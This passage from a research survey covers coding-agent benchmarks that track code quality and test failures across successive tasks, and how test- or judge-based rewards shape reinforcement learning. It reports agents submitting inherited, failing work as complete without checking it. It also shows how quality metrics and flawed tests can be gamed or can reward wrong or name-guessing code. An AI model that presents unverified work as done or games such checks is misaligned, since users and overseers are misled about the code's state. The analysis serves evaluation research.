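Suppose the search tool misses one type of JavaScript file at the second checkpoint, and the agent never notices. If the agent then does all the new work at the third checkpoint correctly, that checkpoint counts as solved in the isolated and core rates but not in the strict rate, because a test from the second checkpoint still fails. This is an inherited test failure, meaning that a test of earlier work already fails in the code the new task starts from.

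None of the 15 models solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints), and the best isolated rate, at 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core rate, at 67.3%. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the average isolated rate fell from about 26% to 7%.

This fall doesn't prove that the agents' earlier code held them back, because later checkpoints may be harder. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to start agents on the same late checkpoints with a clean program. The low strict rates also need caution, because the agent has to infer unstated edge cases from the specification. Hidden tests that depend on such inferences can reject reasonable code, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed. Orlanski and colleagues refined ambiguous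 tests after trial runs and had a second author review each problem, but they report no outside audit.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

The researchers also measure two kinds of decline in how the code is organized. Both measures are static metrics, not model judgments.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the code branches. Each function f gets a mass:

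mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Here CC is the cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. The square root keeps sheer length from dominating. Then

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Print the results | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
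| Find the matches | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only the third function is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/161, or 0.75. Suppose the agent adds a feature by putting more branches into that function, which grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 20. Its mass doubles to 240, and erosion rises to 240/281, or 0.85.

The metric is easy to game. Suppose someone cuts the large function into four pieces of 36 lines each, with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5. The program has as many branches as before, but no function has a complexity above 10, so erosion drops to zero. The split might be an improvement if each piece does one clear job, but it might be worthless if the pieces share a dozen variables and make sense only when read in order. *scb-check*, a software package that computes these masses, also flags functions that merely pass their inputs on to another function, but it would not flag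 these four because each contains real logic.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

Verbosity is the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern or are duplicates, and a line that is both counts once. If 50 of 200 lines match a pattern and 30 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35. The paper uses 137 rules to find wasteful patterns. Some are hard to dispute, such as the rule against converting data to text and straight back again. Others are matters of taste. One of the paper's examples of verbose code selects items with a list comprehension (a compact Python loop) instead of the function `filter`, but many Python programmers prefer the comprehension.

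No published study seems to have had a model judge rate the quality of each successive version of a program. The first release of SlopCodeBench came closest. Its verbosity score included passages that a model judge had flagged using 45 criteria, such as comments that only narrate the code. The current version uses fixed rules and duplicate detection instead, which makes the scores repeatable but means they can't show whether names are misleading or the code is divided sensibly.

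### How agents' code compares with human code

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which nearly doubled. The density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

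The clearest example is a program Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to manage computing resources. At the first checkpoint, its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth, Opus 4.7 had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. By then the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had grown almost 18-fold.

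For comparison, the researchers computed both metrics for 473 human-run Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from each repository's history. In the table, a step is one checkpoint for the agents and the interval between two sampled commits for the repositories.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
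| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The difference in level between agent and human code is large, whether the human projects are little known or popular. Erosion averaged 0.33 in repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and 0.37 in those with over 10,000. But human code usually becomes more verbose too, and it's hard to compare how fast the two change. A checkpoint can add a major feature to a small new program, while a step in a large, mature repository may change only a tiny part of it.

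A more serious gap is that no human developers attempted the 36 problems. Command-line tools with many options may need more branching than the average repository, whoever writes them. High scores also don't always indicate neglect. The machine learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because it keeps separate code for each family of models. Scikit-learn has an erosion of 0.41, above the human average, even though it is a large and mature project.

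*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found no static property that predicted when working agent code would hinder the next task, so higher scores do not necessarily mean that the next change will be harder.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench tells the agent only to solve the problem and keep track of the libraries it uses. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as giant functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and then clean it up. Solve rates are the percentage of checkpoints solved.

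| Model | Prompt | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | standard | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | anti-slop | 11.2 | 57.1 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | plan-first | 8.2 | 62.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | standard | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | anti-slop | 9.2 | 61.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | plan-first | 9.7 | 63.3 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | standard | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
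| | anti-slop | 9.2 | 63.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | plan-first | 8.2 | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Every model started with cleaner code under either prompt, and three of the six combinations of model and prompt brought average erosion below the human figure of 0.34. But the prompts did little to stop the code from getting worse as the models extended it. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt had better code at the end than at the start.

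The strict rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and the cost per checkpoint rose by about 12%. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 29 solved checkpoints to 18 or 16, depending on the prompt. The paper lists only one run per model and prompt, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Core rates barely changed with the plan-first prompt, which suggests that the additional failures were mostly in edge cases and old features.

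The improvement in the metrics is also less impressive than it looks, because the anti-slop prompt includes instructions to avoid several of the things being measured. An agent told to avoid giant functions will probably write smaller ones, and erosion will fall whether or not the code is split up sensibly.

### Scores in late 2026

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists newer results on its *SlopCode Bench* page as of late November 2026. The page doesn't yet include the most recent models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows some of the entries, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

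| Model and effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
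| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8 | 29.1 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

The best strict rate has risen by only 1.5 points since GPT-5.5, or three more checkpoints. The best core rate has risen from 67.3% to 74.0%. Much stronger models may have improved so little because they still lack something the benchmark measures, or because the tests enforce details nobody could infer. Only an audit of the tests could show which explanation is right.

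The quality scores show no steady trend. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort is the only entry with verbosity below the human average of 0.19, but its erosion is well above the human figure. Astra and Opus 5.5 both had lower erosion and verbosity at higher effort. Differences between entries may reflect the prompt as much as the model, because the page doesn't state which prompt each run used and some of its older entries match the paper's anti-slop and plan-first runs. GPT-5.4, for instance, appears three times, with erosion of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51.

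### Agents that take over a human project

Most software work extends existing code, and other benchmarks start from such code and carry the agent's changes forward. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides stretches of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes. Agents attempted every milestone in two ways, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code they had produced at earlier milestones, a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper under its earlier title, *EvoClaw*.

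Scores exceeded 80% when agents started from human code. When they built on their own code, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. Both settings used the same milestones, so the drop wasn't caused by harder milestones.

The way Deng and colleagues calculate the score explains part of its size. Recall is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixes. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the older tests it breaks:

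precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. An average milestone has about 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,200 pass-to-pass tests. If an agent fixes all 17 but breaks 100 of the others, recall is 1, precision is 18/118, or 0.15, and the score is 0.26. A single early mistake can also cause test failures at dozens of later milestones. The agents added new features at a fairly steady rate, but they did not prevent old features from breaking, and the broken features accumulated.

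Deng and colleagues used a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the causes of failures in Opus 4.6's runs. The judge compared the agent's changes with the human patch and the specification. It attributed about 57% of the failure events to faulty logic and the rest to missing or unnecessary changes. It did not rate the quality of Opus 4.6's code.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, take 100 pairs of versions from real repositories, on average 233 days apart, and have agents work from the older version towards the newer one in up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent implements them. After round i, the code gets a mark aᵢ, which is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed so far. It is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The final score, EvoScore, is a weighted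 average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. For example, if one agent gets marks of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another gets 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, both average 0.5 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the first scores 0.46 and the second 0.59. Chen and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of maintainable code, but the formula uses only test results, so a high score could equally come from an agent that is good at working with messy code.

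Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, and only two versions of Claude Opus got through more than half of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Most models managed this on fewer than a quarter. On the tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 beat the human code on Pylint's score, which mostly reflects surface conventions such as line length and naming. But all 20 did worse than the human code on the Maintainability Index, a composite of older metrics that includes cyclomatic complexity. Tidily formatted code can therefore still have tangled logic, which a judge that gives weight to surface style could easily miss.

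*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has agents upgrade software packages from release to release, so each upgrade builds on the changes made in the one before. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives agents 5 to 15 rounds of requirements, some of which conflict with earlier ones. Only two of the 13 agents tested on *EvoCode-Bench* earned more than half of the available credit, and the ranking differed from the one based on single rounds.

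## Does lower-quality code make an agent's later changes fail?

A low grade for code quality is a prediction that the code will cause trouble when someone changes it. Researchers can check the prediction by having someone change the code. Deng and colleagues found that agents do far worse on their own earlier code than on human code, but that alone doesn't show that the code was hard to change. Some of it was simply broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain to separate these two explanations, and published the results in October 2026 in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

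### The same task from two starting points

SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each episode is a series of three changes by the project's developers, such as bug fixes and new features. The researchers turned each change into a task with a short instruction and hidden tests. They then applied the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if the tests for earlier tasks still passed after each patch, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an agent's code fails an earlier test, the cause can't be a conflict in the project's own history.

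Agents attempt the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from code that contains the agent's own patches. The model, instruction and tests stay the same, and each attempt is a fresh session. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

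Agents solved the new task in about 46% of attempts when they started from the developers' code and 40% when they started from their own. The loss was 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The agents also did the first task twice from identical code, and those results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the loss. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

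Under a stricter standard, the finished code also had to pass the tests for all earlier tasks. Agents then succeeded 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own. Even with the developers' code, which passed every earlier test, agents solved the new task but broke earlier work in about 12% of attempts.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed the earlier tests:

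| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference (points) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

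In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code already failed earlier tests, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. This figure is low partly because old failures count against the new attempt. But agents also solved the new task itself less often, and these pairs account for about nine tenths of the 5.6-point loss.

The last row leaves out 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier patches had already solved the new task, and 18 that the researchers couldn't check. On the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code (interval −0.5 to +6.1). The researchers conclude that an agent's earlier code hurts its later work mainly when that code fails tests, rather than when it works but is hard to change.

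### Inherited test failures and code debt

The paper gives one example of an inherited test failure and one of code debt (working code that is needlessly hard to build on). Both examples come from Claude Code with the DeepSeek model.

The inherited failure comes from unidiff, a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from a string. The developers wrapped the string so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its line-splitting method and failed for the same reason.

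The example of code debt comes from a library that reads crontab schedules, which tell a computer when to run a job. The first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file as another name for its replacement, `range`. The agent replaced `xrange` only inside the function that the task used. Both patches passed the tests for the first task and the next one. The file later gained code from the project's developers that uses `xrange` in other places. A later task was to let a range of weekdays end on Sunday. In the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests for that task failed because `xrange` was not defined.

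This example shows how a narrow fix can work now and cause problems later, but it is imperfect. The developers wrote the later code for a file that defined `xrange`, and they would probably have noticed the problem if they had been working on the agent's version. According to the paper, the benchmark also leaves out commits between the selected changes, so it is unclear how the later code got into the agent's version.

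Some inherited failures have causes other than badly written code. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid patch for the previous task, so the next attempt started without that work. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, names were missing or functions took different inputs than the tests expected. Some of this code may have been reasonable and failed only because the tests required the developers' own names. Mismatched names don't explain the whole effect, though, because the loss on the new task was still 4.4 points when the code ran and only its results were wrong.

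Agents may leave old failures alone because nobody asks for a fix and the tests are hidden from them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SWE-Residual* that failures often remain even when fixing them is part of the task. They collected 198 failed attempts that cheaper models had submitted as complete. They then gave five newer agents, including GPT-6 Sol, the original request and the code or machine as the earlier model had left it, without warning them that the attempt had failed.

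Agents' success rates on DeepSWE were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower, depending on the agent, when they inherited code than when they started the same tasks from scratch. The inherited code was usually close to correct, with the median attempt already passing 98.4% of the hidden tests. But in 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, even though the same agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. In one run, the agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the project's tests and submitted the code without editing any files. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that agents let the inherited work define what is left to do instead of checking it against the request.

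### How much does SWE-Maintain rule out?

On the new task alone, the difference for the same 619 pairs was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. Working agent code could therefore still cause a loss of nearly four points, which is not small compared with the overall loss of 5.6. The interval from −0.5 to +6.1 appears to rule out all but a tiny disadvantage, but only under the stricter standard, which also counts whether the agent avoided breaking earlier work.

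The 619 pairs are also a selected group, because agents get into it by succeeding on earlier tasks. Even when they started from the developers' code, the agents passed all tests more than twice as often in this group as in the one with inherited failures. Comparing both starting points on the same task controls for task difficulty, but not for how the code was selected. Suppose an agent writes a tangled function, loses track of one branch and breaks a test. The next pair then belongs to the group with inherited failures, even though poor structure caused the failure. Splitting the pairs this way can therefore hide the effect of code debt that causes bugs.

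Technical debt also has little chance to build up in the benchmark, because the developers' typical patch changes 17 lines in one file and an agent inherits at most two of its own patches. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, so an agent can read most of it before starting. In a large project, it would have to rely much more on clear names and sensible boundaries to find the right place for a change.

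All these outcomes are test results, so a patch counts as a full success even if it took twice the work or left the code worse. The researchers also measured work in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. On the 325 pairs solved from both starting points, agents used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code, a difference that could be chance. OpenHands was the exception, at 19% more.

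Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the agent's earlier patches, including size and complexity, and none predicted trouble on the next task. But the agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code and failed when it started from its own in only 36 of the 619 pairs, so the estimate for complexity is very uncertain. A one-standard-deviation increase in complexity could plausibly cut the odds of such a failure to a tenth or multiply them by five.

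The same analysis hints that quality matters, because less complex patches were associated with more cases in which the agent succeeded only when it started from its own code. But the researchers examined 24 such associations, and about one could easily look significant by chance. The most consistent result was that if the agent had already worked on functions that the next task needed, it was more likely to succeed only when it started from its own code, and it used fewer tokens.

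### Cleaner and messier copies of the same program

A more direct test of code debt is to change the quality of the code while keeping its behavior the same. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) did this with six Java and Python projects. Agents made messier copies of three clean projects by merging functions, duplicating logic and adding unused code, and cleaner copies of three messier projects by fixing problems that the static analyzer SonarQube had flagged. Both versions of each project had to pass the same tests, or slightly adapted ones where the restructuring required it.

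The researchers then gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33 tasks on both copies, ten times each. The instructions described only outward behavior, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner copies and 92.1% on the messier ones, so cleaner code didn't make it more successful. But on the cleaner copies it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

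The reduction in tokens read depended on the task. For changes that spanned several modules, the agent read about 11% fewer tokens on the cleaner copies. For changes inside one complicated function or class, it read nearly the same number, because the cleanup had often spread the same logic over more functions. In one project, the cleanup had replaced two very long functions with named helpers that the agent could search for by name, and it read 35% fewer tokens on that task. In another, the cleanup had added helpers around the main logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more.

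Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube, so they have an interest in showing that clean code helps. Their result on pass rates goes against that interest, but it has limits. Pass rates were above 90%, which left little room for cleaner code to improve them. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent broke any of the project's existing tests, and breaking earlier work caused most of the failures in SWE-Maintain. Each attempt covered a single task, so a messy patch couldn't affect later work.

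Other work also links code quality more clearly to the number of tokens agents use than to whether they succeed. CodeHealth is a static metric from the company CodeScene that rates files from 1 to 10 and marks them down for problems such as overly complex functions. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 agent-written pull requests that a group of AI agents then reviewed and fixed. Each extra point of CodeHealth went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, for code of the same size in the same language and project. Complex functions and conditions predicted how many tokens the fixes took, but duplicated code did not. SlopCodeBench's verbosity score rose mainly because of duplication, so the rise may not mean that the code takes more tokens to fix.

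*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that when medium-sized models restructured existing code, they changed its behavior by mistake less often if it had a high CodeHealth score. Claude Code showed no significant difference. Stronger agents may handle messy code better, or the code may not have been messy enough to affect them, since few files in the sample scored below 7.

### Why longer runs could turn out differently

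All of this is consistent with SlopCodeBench, where complexity accumulated in a few large functions as agents extended their programs. The structure may get worse for several rounds before it affects whether a change works. Worse structure may also make changes require more work without making them fail, as in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment. Or it may cause failures indirectly, because an agent that edits a 240-line function is more likely to break an old feature, which then interferes with later tasks.

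Longer sequences such as SWE-Milestone show the damage from broken features but not what caused the features to break. Deng and colleagues found that agents sustained their performance better over time when they explored the code before changing it and tested their work carefully. This fits the view that inherited failures cause most of the harm, but poor structure could still be one reason the bugs appeared.

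An experiment could separate these explanations by starting from a program late in a long run. Researchers would make one copy in which they repair the failing tests but leave the structure alone, and another in which they clean up the structure but leave the same tests failing. An agent would then do the next several tasks on both copies and on the original. The explanations predict different results:

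| Main cause of later failures | After repairing the failing tests | After cleaning up the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited failures, whatever the structure | Success recovers | Success barely changes |
| Code debt makes each new task harder | Part of the loss remains | Success on new tasks rises |
| Code debt causes new bugs | Success recovers, then falls again | Old failures remain, but fewer new ones appear |

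If code structure affected only how much work an agent has to do, cleaning up the code would save tokens without changing how often the agent succeeds. Trivedi and Schmitt suggest using their paired copies on a series of tasks, but no one seems to have published this experiment. It also seems that no one has studied whether a model judge's score for code quality predicts how the agent's next task will go. The same experiment could test this if a judge rated every copy before the agent started.

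### When other developers take over the code

People may need clean code more than agents do, because a person can't reread a whole project in minutes. The best experiment on this is *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg, Hewett and colleagues. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

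The second group took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

The experiment can rule out only large effects. Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. About half of all participants took breaks, which means many of the times are their own estimates. As in the passing group of SWE-Maintain, nobody inherited broken code, because the researchers handed on only solutions that had passed acceptance tests.

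The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used assistants that completed lines or answered questions. Its results may not apply to code that an agent writes largely on its own. One participant came closer to that by letting the AI do as much as possible. That participant's solution added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. CodeHealth averages over files, so a program's score does not drop because it is far longer than necessary.

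### Bug fixes and reverts in real projects

Studies of real projects include code that turned out to be wrong. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months after the lines were merged. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher.

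The reasons for the changes differed more clearly. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines, reaching 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. Agents' lines were not significantly more likely to be restructured, as would be expected if developers were cleaning up poor-quality code. But developers can also leave awkward code in place for years, so a low rate of restructuring doesn't show that the code is easy to work with.

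The results varied greatly between projects. Later commits replaced agents' lines sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The relative rate was roughly 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. Review may catch faults before they reach the project, or projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

Other studies of how long agents' code survives disagree with each other. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in the same projects when every pull request counted equally. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analyzed lines from 215 projects in 88 ways to test how much such results depend on the method. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than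 human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that its lines changed sooner than human lines when each line was treated as independent. After the researchers accounted for lines in the same project changing together, only three of the 22 still found this, no more than chance would produce.

Rahman and colleagues also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result for bug fixes depended on how they sorted commits into types. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules backed up by a language model, and the resulting labels matched one author's labels almost perfectly on 100 commits. Their finding is therefore plausible, but it needs to be confirmed with other data and a larger check of the labels.

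Companies often track a simpler measure, the share of changes that someone later reverts, or undoes completely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

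This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but most of the trouble that bad code can cause doesn't lead to a revert. A developer who finds a bug will often fix it and keep the rest of the change, as many did in Xia and Miller's projects, where agents' and human code differed significantly in bug fixes but not in reverts. Developers also have no urgent reason to revert code that works but is hard to extend, and reverting it becomes harder once other code depends on it.

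The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold and all pull requests per developer 1.8-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the total. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new AI-written code.

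## What does a model learn when tests or judges supply the reward?

A grade used as a reward changes the model that wrote the code. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, describe in full. The model writes several solutions to the same task, a grader gives each one a reward, and the program converts each reward into an advantage:

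advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't distinguish the lines that led to the reward from the rest. A cap limits how far one update can shift the model, and an optional penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

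### Eight solutions to one task

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and each gets 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. If six pass, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.58, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.43 = −1.73. A clean solution and a tangled one both get +0.58 if they pass, so the test reward doesn't favor clean code.

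A success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If only one of the eight passes, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), this wastes a lot of training on hard problems, and some researchers therefore reward the share of tests passed. *CodeMidas* (2026) keeps only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

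A quality score can separate the solutions that pass. As an illustration (the formula doesn't come from a study), let the reward be

T(0.5 + 0.5Q)

where T is 1 if the solution passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and Q is a quality score between 0 and 1. Failing solutions still get nothing. Suppose three of the six passing solutions are clean, with Q = 0.9, and three are tangled, with Q = 0.3:

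| Solutions | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward with quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean, passing | 1 | +0.58 | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| Three tangled, passing | 1 | +0.58 | 0.65 | +0.14 |
| Two failing | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.62 |

The model now has a reason to write clean code, and it still has a much stronger reason to write code that passes.

When all eight solutions pass, the quality score supplies the whole signal. If four are clean and four tangled, the clean ones get an advantage of +1 and the tangled ones −1. The size of the difference in scores doesn't matter, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.61 and 0.59 would also produce +1 and −1, even if the gap was only noise in the judge. As a model improves and passes more of its tests, more of its training depends on the quality score. A solution that looks clean but fails on an untested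 input, like patch C in the `page_count` example, could also get the highest advantage.

### When the tests are wrong

A wrong solution that passes gets the same +0.58 as a correct one, so training reinforces the mistake. Very weak tests have a different effect. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI 2026, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 problems picked at random from a dataset called KodCode. The rewards quickly approached 1, the advantages fell to almost zero, and the model barely changed. The researchers then tried a better selection of problems and, finally, better tests:

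| Training data | LiveCodeBench score | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| 10,000 random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| 10,000 problems, without easy ones and those with few tests | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| Filtered problems with new tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

Rewards also approach 1 when problems are too easy, and the filter removed easy problems along with poorly tested ones. The last row is better evidence that the tests themselves matter, though the gain is small and the table gives no margins of error.

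To make the new tests, a language model wrote two programs for each problem. One checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and the other generates inputs, including edge cases and very large ones. A known correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The researchers then cut the tests to about 20 per problem, keeping those that caught faulty solutions written by models of different sizes. On a second dataset, TACO, four models trained with such tests averaged 0.8 to 1.8 points more than with the dataset's original tests. (The paper prints a larger gain for one of them, but the benchmark scores beside it don't support that figure.)

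Tests that are too strict cause a different problem, because they fail correct patches. Suppose all eight patches are correct, but the test requires a function name that the task never mentions, and one patch happens to use it. That patch gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the model learns to guess names. If no patch uses the name, the model learns nothing from the task, even though all eight patches are correct.

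*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a filter for such tasks. A model judge explores the repository, reads the tests, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Judging the match was harder than judging clarity. When the judge was given examples and the reference patch, 76% of the tasks it approved on this point were sound by human standards, and it approved 87% of the sound ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third. Tasks that the model never solved included many more faulty ones, so constant failure is a poor sign that a task is a useful challenge.

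### Training on generated tests

Human-written tests are scarce, so researchers also train models to write them. An obvious reward for a test is whether it accepts all the correct solutions, but a test that accepts everything would get full marks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this in a method called CURE. One model writes both solutions and tests, and a program runs every solution against every test. A small set of trusted tests determines which solutions are correct. Each generated test is then rewarded as follows:

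- if it accepts every correct solution, it earns one point for each wrong solution it rejects;
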